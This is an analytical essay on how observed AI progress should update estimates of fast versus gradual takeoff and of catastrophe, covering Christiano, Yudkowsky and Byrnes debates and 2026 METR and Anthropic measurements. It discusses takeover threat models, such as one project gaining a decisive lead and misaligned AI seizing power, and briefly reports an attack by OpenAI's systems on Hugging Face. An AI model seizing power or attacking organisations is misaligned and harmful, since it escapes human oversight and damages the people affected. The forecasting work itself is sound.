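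The post shows that quick progress raised Yudkowsky's credence in fast takeoff. The first premise also requires that a fast takeoff would have raised his estimate of catastrophe, and the post only hints at this. He called the assumption that AI cannot quickly absorb what humans have learned "world-wrecking", meaning that the world ends if the assumption is false, so he considered catastrophe close to certain if AI can learn that fast. But he did not say that the world survives if AI learns slowly. If he thought it probably ends in that case too, a fast takeoff could have raised his estimate only a little.

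Someone could therefore feel vindicated in an argument about speed without becoming any more afraid. A person who put the chance of catastrophe at 98 percent might have greeted a sudden takeoff with "I told you so" and changed their estimate by one point. The question about vindication is good for finding out whether a person's beliefs depended on speed at all, but poor for finding out by how much. That requires their estimates of catastrophe for a fast takeoff and for a gradual one, preferably given before anyone knows which is happening. The next best source is the person's old writings, followed by their present recollection.

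Some people try to avoid the question by claiming that their theory predicts nothing in particular until the very end. If a theory does predict the same events as its rivals until then, AlphaGo Zero is not evidence for it. Carlsmith describes a version of this claim in which the theory makes no confident predictions before everyone dies, except the ones its supporters want credit for afterwards.

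### Two posts that reasoned this way in 2026

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, revised an estimate he had published a year earlier. He used Shapira's Doom Train, a list of eleven claims of which anyone who doesn't believe in doom must accept at least one. He gave a probability to every claim except the last, which is about whether worrying over doom is bad reasoning. He merged two of the claims, that AI development is safe and that AI will improve at a manageable pace, into the claim that if a misaligned AI emerges, meaning one whose aims conflict with ours, humans will identify it and stop it from taking over the world.

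He raised his credence in this merged claim from 20 to 30 percent. He wrote that people worried about AI had long feared that the danger would jump from none to enough to cause human extinction, leaving no time to respond. He thought the past year had "disproven this hypothesis" because several serious but non-catastrophic incidents had occurred, such as an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, and laboratories and officials had begun to react. He still thought developers would probably fail to stop a rogue superintelligence in time.

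This is an everyday version of the argument from gradual progress. Robins thought a sudden jump would have been very bad, did not observe one, and became more hopeful about that part of the problem.

Multiplying his probabilities through the list reproduces the totals he gives, 37.5 percent in 2025 and 42.2 percent in 2026. This change alone would have lowered his estimate from 37.5 to 34.1 percent. With his other 2026 figures in place, it lowered the estimate from 46.9 to 42.2 percent. The total still rose because he had become less hopeful on other points. He cut his credence that human-level AI is not coming soon from 15 to 5 percent, and his credence that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30 to 15 percent.

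Robins's final figure rose much more, from 3.38 to 17.42 percent, mostly for reasons unrelated to events. In 2025 he had cut his own estimate more than tenfold, partly out of respect for expert forecasters and partly because AI developers and governments seemed calm. In 2026 he decided that this had been a mistake. He now averages his 42.2 percent with the forecasters' 0.88 percent, giving theirs a weight of 60 percent. The year of gradual progress had made him more hopeful on the one question where speed was a factor, though anyone who saw only his two headline figures would think it had frightened him.

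"Disproven" is too strong. The incidents showed that AI systems can cause alarming but limited damage before any of them can cause a catastrophe, but not that every later step will be small. Robins is more cautious a few sentences later, when he says it now seems more likely that the risks will emerge continuously. His revision also rests partly on people's reactions to the incidents, which are good news about institutions as much as about takeoff speed. A gradual takeoff that everybody ignored would not have given him the same reason for hope.

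*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* starts from a more pessimistic position. It says that casual optimists, who point out that Anthropic's AI model Claude is nice and can do a bit of moral philosophy, have not answered the real worry, which is that long training by trial and error, together with the AI's reflection on its own goals, will produce systems that pursue aims of their own. But it still finds some encouragement in the way AI has developed, because the first AI to transform the economy might be, in many ways, "really dumb".

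In a gradual takeoff, the argument goes, the least capable AI that can transform the economy will arrive first. The author thinks people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubted that anyone could build such useful systems without also giving them dangerous abilities. The post treats today's language models as substantial evidence that it can be done. Much of the author's trust in current models comes from their being too weak to seize power if they tried.

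Robins mostly takes for granted that the chance of catastrophe might be lower after a gradual takeoff. Replies defending the post give two mechanisms for this. Weak but useful AI could do much of the research needed to make stronger AI safe, and companies and society could become more concerned and spend a larger share of their effort on safety.

Other commenters disputed the size of the effect or whether there was one. One wrote that most of the risk comes from the overwhelming superintelligences that follow the first useful systems by a few years. Another argued that alignment research has helped the people making AI more powerful about as much as the people making it safe, so more of it would not improve the odds. The post's defender accepted the first point. They said the conclusion was only that research on controlling AI and on automating alignment work looked viable and important,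 and a catastrophe estimate of 50 percent still seemed reasonable to them. They also thought the good news would weaken as companies relied more on training by trial and error.

These objections shrink the gap between the two conditional estimates. Suppose they persuade Anna that a gradual takeoff has an 85 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, rather than 50 percent. Her initial estimate of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85, or 89 percent, and it falls by only 4 points when she learns that takeoff is gradual. The drop is small despite her 80 percent confidence in a fast takeoff, because it equals 0.8 times the gap between the two estimates, which is now only 5 points.

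Another commenter defended the institute's record by saying that its researchers had deliberately tried to list everything that could go wrong, and a thorough list will include many troubles that never happen. This is a fair warning about how to apply the test of vindication. Mentioning a danger isn't the same as calling it likely, and how much its absence should reassure someone depends only on the probability they gave it. The defence doesn't help someone who gave a fast takeoff a probability of 80 percent.

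### Two weak points

The argument assumes that takeoff must be either fast or gradual, but progress might also stall. The absence of a sudden takeoff therefore doesn't show that takeoff is gradual.

The other weak point is the third premise. Nobody has watched a takeoff from beginning to end. People have seen the approach to one, and perhaps its first stretch. That can lower someone's credence in a fast takeoff without bringing it to zero, and their catastrophe estimate should then fall by only part of the full amount:

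fall = [old P(F) − new P(F)] × [P(C|F) − P(C|G)]

This holds if the evidence bears only on speed and doesn't change either conditional estimate. If the evidence so far lowers Anna's confidence in a fast takeoff from 80 to 40 percent, her catastrophe estimate should fall from 82 to 66 percent. If it lowers her confidence only to 75 percent, her catastrophe estimate should fall to 80 percent.

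## Slower than what: measures, baselines and the possibility of a stall

People who call takeoff slower than expected may mean that it is taking longer, that it is happening without sudden jumps, or that no single project has pulled far ahead of the others. They may also have started from very different expectations. Whether gradual progress should make them less pessimistic depends on which they mean and on whether they once thought progress might level off. Someone who did may have to become more pessimistic on learning that takeoff is gradual.

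### Duration, jumps and concentration

The length of a takeoff depends on the chosen start and end points. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled takeoff as a result of growing computing power and better algorithms. He measured it from when AI could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AI reaches the end point by 2100, he gave about a 50 percent chance that this would take less than three years. When he counted only the tasks involved in AI research and development, the chance fell to about 30 percent. He expected AI to automate its own development before the rest of the economy, so the first measure starts when AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. He warned that the figures were not robust.

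He also distinguished what AI can do from what people use it for. He thought the use of aligned AI might take about ten years to spread from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers resist it and people are cautious about handing over decisions. Misaligned AI could have a much more sudden effect by seizing power as soon as it was able to.

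A takeoff can be short without any jump in progress. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective computing power to grow more than fivefold a year by then, and perhaps a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take just under six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate. If the gap were only tenfold, which he thought possible from a comparison of chimpanzee and human brains, the same rates would close it in seventeen months or six months. Even assuming continuous progress, he put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15 percent.

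AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. Chess programs, for instance, made a bit over five years of progress in one step in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technologies that people care about, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. It was not convinced by any argument that AI would be an exception, though it considered the question open. Because the measure is relative to the earlier pace, a five-year jump is a much larger advance in a field that was already moving fast than in one that was hardly moving.

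The LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff may bring superintelligence sooner, because AI helps to build better AI throughout. A sharp takeoff suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. He thinks the word "slow" has made people confuse the shape of a takeoff with its date. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* separates the two, and argues that a slow and continuous takeoff is both safer and more likely if advanced AI arrives soon. Suppose someone used to expect human-level AI in the 2040s and a takeoff lasting a week, and now expects human-level AI by 2030 and a takeoff lasting three years. The longer takeoff is good news, but there is less time to prepare for it, so their estimate of the probability of catastrophe could reasonably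 rise or fall.

Concentration is the degree to which one project leads all the others. AI Impacts argues that a single party probably needs a large jump to gain a decisive advantage. Others doubt this, because a modest lead can matter a lot when everything is moving quickly. In one scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their results but keep learning from everyone else's. The best project starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. By then, a six-month lead is equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, so the project might be able to take over the world even though progress was continuous.

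Which features of a takeoff should reassure someone depends on what they feared. If they feared that engineers would have no chance to learn from weaker systems, the danger was jumps in capability. As long as each system is only a little more capable than the last, people can use the weaker one to help supervise the stronger one, even if the whole takeoff lasts only months. If they feared that governments would react too late, the danger was a short takeoff, and if they feared that a single project would escape all outside control, it was concentration in one project. A smooth three-year takeoff in which one secretive company gets far ahead should calm someone who worried about jumps, but it should do little to ease Hanson's worry about a project more powerful than everyone else combined.

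### Measuring takeoff by economic output

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This combines several of these features in one observable quantity. He proposed similar conditions at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The test concerns the time before superintelligence because he thought people disagreed about that period. He said most people working on alignment already agreed that progress would be very fast once AI reached human level.

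Surprisingly, a slow takeoff could affect the world sooner than a fast one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) commentary, Yudkowsky quotes Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI "has a larger impact on the world, sooner". If weak AI transforms the economy before strong AI arrives, the economy must change earlier than it would if little happened until the end. Yudkowsky objects that this comparison holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, when that date also depends on how AI works. He would draw the slow curve as starting a little before the fast one peaks and reaching the top later. The safest version of Christiano's claim is therefore that large effects come before superintelligence.

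Years of normal economic growth are evidence against a gradual takeoff, at least by Christiano's measure. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and predicted that things would become strange before the end. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end, and someone who expects AI progress to level off also expects ordinary growth.

A takeoff can pass the test and still look abrupt. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI output is added to human output and triples every year. If human output stays flat, total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two to four times human output. AI's output is a third of humanity's one year before this doubling begins, and 1/81 four years before. Over those four years, total output grows by about 2, 7, 20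 and then 50 percent a year. It almost exactly doubles, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as gradual. Yet three years before the one-year doubling begins, AI produces less than 4 percent as much as humans.

If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would first double within a year when AI went from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. AI would have added only about 12 percent to the total in the four years before that, so the takeoff would count as fast. In this model, the border between fast and gradual is growth of roughly threefold a year. People living through either kind of takeoff might be equally alarmed.

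The test also depends on how readily people adopt AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, listed what a four-year doubling would require, and Yudkowsky endorsed the list. Developers would have to build AI capable enough to transform the economy, and that AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies would have to use it in a wide range of industries, and regulators would have to let them. If any of these conditions fails, takeoff counts as fast. That could happen even if engineers had spent years testing weaker systems, and the takeoff would then lack one of the main features that made people fear a fast one. One forecaster who followed the debate said their credence in a fast takeoff would be about 85 percent if they used the output test instead of an intuitive idea of takeoff speed.

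Christiano meant to set the threshold beyond anything in history. AI Impacts checked this against estimates of past world output and found two apparent precedents, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Both date from roughly the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted that he had probably been wrong, though he doubted the ancient figures.

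Ajeya Cotra, who has written widely used forecasts of AI progress, prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology. On the blog Planned Obsolescence she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. In her version of a fast takeoff, superhuman AI appears within months, while physical technology barely improves, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. In a slow takeoff the feedback loop also needs robots and factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many people who are not worried about AI expect no takeoff at all, because they think that automating science would speed up research only modestly, or merely stop it from slowing down.

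### Slower than whose forecast

The oldest baseline comes from Yudkowsky's May 2008 post *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that in everyday life, people picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. He instead drew a line with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the line continued far to the right. Many readers took this to mean that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once.

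The line has no time axis, so it does not strictly imply any duration. It can be read as a claim about how much room there is above human intelligence, and evidence about the pace of AI development hardly bears on that. But Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated the distance between the two men. He added that his peers had clearly bet against him on this point and that he had won, because AI covered the distance in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years. By his own standard, he predicted too fast a passage, but he thinks he was closer than those who expected a long one.

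Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast of the whole takeoff was wider than people tend to remember. As Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought the process could take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started measuring, but not decades. A three-year takeoff should greatly surprise someone who remembers "a few hours" but need not surprise someone who remembers "a few years". Most of the later alarm about foom concerned the short end of that range, and anyone who claims the long end now should be able to show that they gave it some probability then.

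Christiano's baseline is the roughly one in three chance of a fast takeoff that Alexander reported him giving. Christiano later put the chance that takeoff would fail his output test at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined at only 10 to 20 percent. Suppose he thought catastrophe was 30 percentage points more likely in either kind of fast takeoff than in a gradual one. Ruling out any takeoff that fails the test, leaving only a gradual one, would then lower his estimate of catastrophe by 9 points. If only Yudkowsky's version carried the extra danger, ruling it out would lower the estimate by 3 to 6 points.

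*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a much more recent baseline. In it, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence within a year. This differs a good deal from a foom that happens over a weekend in an obscure laboratory, because people inside the leading company can see much of the process and AI speeds up AI research step by step. One participant in the debate argued that a takeoff on roughly this schedule would still be what Christiano called fast, since the rest of the world would hardly have changed before superintelligence arrived.

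A three-year passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would be far slower than a foom lasting a weekend. It would also be slower than the takeoff in *AI 2027* and Davidson's best guess of less than a year. Yet it could easily fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The baseline that matters is the one behind a person's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who first formed an estimate in 2025, after reading *AI 2027*, had already taken account of the gradual progress of the years before. They shouldn't lower it again because progress was slower than Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

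### Three possible outcomes

The simple argument assumed that takeoff must be either fast or gradual. A stall, in which progress levels off and no takeoff happens in the period considered, changes the result. Suppose Clara gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.3, a gradual one 0.4 and a stall 0.3. She thinks catastrophe would follow with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. Her starting estimate is:

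0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.54

Her estimate rises to 90 percent if she learns that takeoff is fast, and to 60 percent if she learns that it is gradual. Only a stall would lower it, to 10 percent.

Her estimates are consistent with conservation of expected evidence. Her two possible rises, 36 points with probability 0.3 and 6 points with probability 0.4, add up to 13.2 points when weighted by probability. The possible fall, 44 points with probability 0.3, also comes to 13.2. The theorem requires her estimate to fall on average over the outcomes other than a fast takeoff, but not in each one, and here only a stall lowers it.

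The general rule follows from subtracting the starting estimate from P(C|G). Writing S for a stall:

P(C|G) − P(C) = P(S) × [P(C|G) − P(C|S)] − P(F) × [P(C|F) − P(C|G)]

Learning that takeoff is gradual rules out a stall, which is bad news, and a fast takeoff, which is good news. For Clara, the bad news adds 0.3 × 50 = 15 points to her estimate of the risk and the good news subtracts 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, for a net rise of 6.

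Her update is easier to follow in two steps. If she learns only that there will be no fast takeoff, the probability of a gradual takeoff becomes four in seven and that of a stall three in seven, and her estimate falls from 54 to about 39 percent. It has to fall, because a fast takeoff would have raised it. If she then learns that there will be no stall either, it rises to 60 percent. So learning only that no fast takeoff has occurred should reassure her, and only the further discovery that a takeoff is happening can remove that reassurance.

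Her credence in a stall determines the answer. The next table keeps her three estimates of danger and splits whatever probability remains after the stall between fast and gradual takeoff in the same 3 to 4 ratio.

| Credence in a stall | Starting catastrophe estimate | Change on learning that takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | falls 13 points |
| 10% | 67% | falls 7 points |
| 20% | 60% | almost none |
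| 30% | 54% | rises 6 points |
| 50% | 41% | rises 19 points |

People who took a stall seriously can therefore consistently keep their estimate of the risk or raise it. This applies to many sceptics of rapid AI progress. Somebody who thought in 2015 that AI would most likely level off, and that it would be dangerous if it didn't, has good reason to be more worried after seeing a gradual takeoff, even if a sudden one would have worried them more.

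Christiano is an intermediate case. He put 10 to 20 percent on no singularity (no explosive acceleration of progress), which is close to a stall. With 30 percent on a fast takeoff, 15 on a stall, 55 on a gradual takeoff and Clara's estimates of danger, which are not Christiano's own, the initial estimate of danger would be 61.5 percent. Learning that takeoff is gradual would lower it by 1.5 points, so someone with quite ordinary credences may barely change their estimate.

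People who were already sure that a takeoff was coming cannot use this defence. They gave a stall no probability, so the first term of the formula is zero and the simple argument applies in full. People who were very confident of a fast takeoff can't use it either, because they had too little probability left for a stall. Anna gave a fast takeoff 80 percent and thought it 40 points more dangerous than a gradual one. Even if she had assigned 15 of her remaining 20 percent to a stall with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, her estimate would still have to fall from 76 to 50 percent. In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed that self-improvement might peter out, which could have led to something like a stall, but this helps him only in proportion to the probability he gave that outcome.

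The defence also depends on how safe a stall would have been, and therefore on the period a catastrophe estimate covers. A stall that lasts until 2040 makes a catastrophe before 2040 much less likely, but it may only postpone one. If Clara's estimate covers all future time, she might put the chance of catastrophe after a stall at 40 percent rather than 10. Her starting estimate is then 63 percent, and learning that takeoff is gradual lowers it by 3 points. If she put the chance of catastrophe after a stall at exactly 30 percent and kept her other figures, the news would not change her estimate.

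Someone who uses a stall to explain an unchanged estimate must have found the prospect of a stall reassuring, so any sign that AI progress was levelling off should have lowered their estimate noticeably at the time. If they dismissed every such sign because they were certain that progress would continue, they were not giving a stall the probability that their explanation now requires.

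## How strongly progress so far bears on takeoff speed

Progress so far has been gradual, but under most forecasts of a sudden takeoff, the years beforehand look ordinary too. How much this progress should change anyone's forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable such progress is before a sudden takeoff with how probable it is before a gradual one.

### What a quiet year is worth

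Anna, from the earlier examples, gave a fast takeoff 80 percent. She put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent after a fast takeoff and 50 percent after a gradual one. Suppose she also thinks that, if takeoff is going to be fast, it has a 10 percent chance of starting in any given year. Five years then pass without one. If takeoff is going to be fast, the probability of five quiet years was 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59. If takeoff is going to be gradual, it was 1. Her odds on a fast takeoff were 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 0.59 gives 2.36 to 1, which is a credence of 70 percent. Her catastrophe estimate becomes:

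0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.78

Five quiet years have lowered her estimate from 82 to 78 percent. Learning for certain that takeoff is gradual would have lowered it to 50 percent, a drop about eight times as large.

The small fall satisfies conservation of expected evidence. At the start, Anna put the probability of seeing a fast takeoff within the five years at 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.33. Seeing one would have raised her estimate by 8 points. She put the probability of seeing none at the remaining 0.67, and that outcome lowers her estimate by just under 4 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are each about 2.6 points.

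The result depends heavily on the yearly chance she started with.

| Yearly chance that a fast takeoff starts, if there will be one | Credence in a fast takeoff after five quiet years | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 81% |
| 10% | 70% | 78% |
| 20% | 57% | 73% |
| 40% | 24% | 59% |

Someone who thought five years ago that a sudden takeoff could come any month should therefore be much less confident in one now, while someone who expected it at some point this century should be only slightly less confident. If the fast-takeoff view implies a 10 percent chance of takeoff each year, Anna would need about thirteen years without one before she thought a gradual takeoff was as likely as a fast one.

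A constant yearly chance of takeoff is a crude assumption. People who expect a sudden takeoff usually think it starts when AI crosses some threshold of ability, and hardly anyone thinks it starts on a set date. A year without a sudden takeoff should therefore be weak evidence against their view when AI is far below the threshold, and strong evidence when AI is close to it. Measuring progress would be better than counting years, if both sides could agree on a measure. Christiano proposed one in 2023, and the argument that followed is the most careful so far about this step.

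### Christiano and Byrnes on AI revenue

Christiano suggested using the yearly revenue of general AI systems to measure how much effect AI has before growth becomes explosive. On the gradual view, that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI can double world output every year, so full automation looks like the continuation of a trend. On the fast view, revenue reaches a smaller figure by then. Christiano didn't know how much smaller, so he guessed a range from 10 million dollars, which he associated with ten people in a basement, to 10 trillion, just short of the gradual forecast. He spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten between them.

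He guessed that large general systems would earn about 1 billion dollars in 2023. Growth from 10 million to 1 billion covers two of the six factors of ten, so by his reckoning a third of the possible sudden takeoffs should already have happened. None had. That was only two thirds as probable if takeoff is sudden as if it is gradual, so the odds should shift towards a gradual takeoff by a factor of 3/2. If revenue reached 100 billion dollars without a sudden takeoff, the factor would be 3.

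This would lower Anna's credence in a fast takeoff from 80 percent to 73 percent at 1 billion dollars in revenue, 57 percent at 100 billion and 40 percent at 1 trillion. Her catastrophe estimate would fall from 82 percent to 79, 73 and 66 percent at the same revenue levels. Her update at 1 billion dollars is slightly smaller than her update after five quiet years at 10 percent a year, and the larger drops come only if revenue keeps growing.

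Christiano complained that people who expected a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, had not acknowledged this evidence. He granted that the record was consistent with their view, but thought this was only because the view allows nearly anything until right at the end. He also granted that no comparable evidence could favour a fast takeoff before it happened. Suppose Bob thinks the world will end at some random moment before a deadline, and Alice thinks it will end exactly on the deadline. Every uneventful day counts against Bob, and this is fair because a sudden end on any of those days would have refuted Alice.

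Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way human brains do, disagreed. He thought a fast takeoff was probable, meaning that the singularity would come less than two years after it became common knowledge how the algorithms for artificial general intelligence (AGI) work. AGI is AI with the broad human ability to work out things it does not already know. Byrnes thought nobody had yet built even a precursor to AGI, and he did not count large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as one.

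So his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money language models would make, and he objected when Christiano assigned him a forecast spread evenly from 10 million to 10 trillion dollars. He compared himself to a physicist who believes in the conservation of energy. The physicist can't derive tritium's half-life from that law and has to use other beliefs about nuclear physics to predict it, but nobody thinks worse of the law for that.

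Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed can't be isolated in this way. If AI that falls short of AGI transforms the world first, then takeoff has been slow, and AGI in Byrnes's sense is no longer the main thing for people working on AI risk to think about. Anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff is therefore also forecasting that lesser AI will stay below some level of impact. They can decide which levels they consider unlikely. For example, if they think lesser AI could easily reach 1 trillion dollars a year but not 10 trillion, all of their updating will happen between those two figures.

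If Anna took that option, her estimate would stay at 82 percent while AI revenue grew to $1 trillion, then fall to 50 percent as revenue approached $10 trillion. Declining to predict anything about the early stages would postpone her update without making it smaller. It seems to me that the tritium comparison fails here, because no amount of evidence about tritium could bear on the conservation of energy in that way.

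Byrnes accepted part of this. He expected AI to have less impact than farming or industry until somebody built something importantly different from a language model. But he thought lesser AI might become about as important as the internet or the printing press and then level off. That would be enormous by everyday standards but would hardly change the outlook for AGI. Christiano asked where it would level off, and why 1 trillion dollars should be possible but not 10 trillion.

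Byrnes replied that the translation industry was supposedly worth 60 billion dollars a year, and that tourists were already using free machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that nobody reasonable could have predicted that AI would stay below 1 billion dollars a year forever, so people learned nothing when it reached that figure. The controversial forecast was an AI industry of more than 100 trillion dollars, and he said there was no evidence for that yet.

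He was right that an observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 if both sides thought it nearly certain, but he and Christiano disagreed about whether both sides had. Christiano had not found it obvious that a system trained to imitate human text would handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He thought such results were almost certain if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and 25 percent likely if they weren't, which he considered a generous estimate. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Christiano's credence that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation had gone from 25 to 50 percent.

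Byrnes then agreed that everyone surprised by language models, including himself, had to update on what the models could do. He thought the revenue gave no further reason to update, as it was tiny compared with an information technology industry of more than 1 trillion dollars a year. He still expected language models to end up assisting skilled people rather than replacing them, but said he could be totally wrong.

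Another participant defended Yudkowsky by arguing that someone who believes that only a strong kind of thinking, as distinct from a weak kind, leads to general intelligence will look for signs of it in what the models write and pay little attention to their earnings. Even a factor of 4 might not change such a person's leading hypothesis. Christiano answered that a factor of 2 is about as much evidence as people normally get in a messy subject, and that ten such factors lower a probability of 99.9 percent to 50 percent. The arithmetic is right, since odds of 999 to 1, halved ten times, are about even. A confident person can reasonably stay confident after one piece of evidence, as long as they still count it when the next one arrives.

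According to another comment, if Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by 2023 and Christiano didn't, its absence favours Christiano by a factor of about 1.5, but it equally favours people who think AGI is impossible. The absence of AGI therefore cannot distinguish a gradual takeoff from a stall. Growing revenue can, at least in part, which is a reason to prefer it as evidence. It is also bad news for somebody like Clara, who had hoped for a stall.

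### Byrnes's view since 2025

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) gives a much more detailed account of the fast takeoff he expects. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that can. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design has to fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates it from the chimpanzee's, yet humans invented science and rockets without anyone adapting their brains to the task.

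He expects this new kind of AI to need very little computing power, perhaps one consumer graphics card to train a system of human ability. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. That research would take at most two years and possibly almost no time, even without self-improvement. Since the new AI would be obscure until shortly before superintelligence, the world would probably not be wildly different from today's when superintelligence arrived.

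This answers some of what Christiano had asked for. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If they did, he would have to give up his central premise, and he expects people to find out fairly soon. He also gives rough dates, "probably 5–25 years" from 2025. Someone with those dates should lose almost no confidence in a fast takeoff if the years before 2030 are quiet. If they spread their probability evenly over the following twenty years, ten quiet years after 2030 would halve their odds on a fast takeoff, lowering a credence of 80 percent to 67 percent.

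One critic replied that a weaker version of the new AI would come first. The critic expected some company to use a huge cluster of chips to train a system that automates much of AI research, and perhaps to combine it with language models, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Byrnes had compared language models to the older Go programs and the new AI to AlphaGo. The critic noted that this comparison suggests language models will automate a substantial share of human work before they are replaced, which is far from Byrnes's picture of a brain in a basement. Byrnes doubted that adding language models would help, because he thought imitating human text would hinder a system that learns as people do. Nobody has built such a system, so evidence about today's AI bears on their disagreement only indirectly.

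When Liron Shapira interviewed Byrnes again in February 2026, Byrnes had stopped saying that language models would plateau. He explained that chess programs have not plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess, and he now says only that language models will always fall short of the brain in some respects. This wording is more accurate but harder to refute, because it allows language models to improve enormously in every other respect. When Shapira pressed him, Byrnes supposed that he would have been surprised by how much they could do. That concession implies that their progress had a likelihood ratio other than 1 for him, although he gave no figure.

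Yudkowsky can't claim the same exemption without explaining why. If AlphaGo Zero's play at Go was evidence about takeoff speed, as he held in 2017, then systems that write software and help with AI research are relevant too.

### The pace of progress at the end of 2026

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It measures them by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. The best models then became too capable for the tests, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

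*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is an update for METR with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

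Steady doubling is evidence against a sudden jump, at least so far, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be long. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, so at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon would grow from a week to a year in about twenty months. AI could therefore go from week-long to year-long tasks by the middle of 2028 on a perfectly smooth curve.

METR also found a large gap in performance between kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics,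 and is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction. If the gap persists, AI will speed up research less than the headline horizon implies. Byrnes, who doubts that language models can cope with real novelty, would also have predicted such a gap.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, finds fairly steady growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, progress accelerated once and has since stayed at roughly the new pace.

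The strongest evidence of a further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From August to October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research there. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI.

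Anthropic's published estimates had been rising too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) The document released with a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

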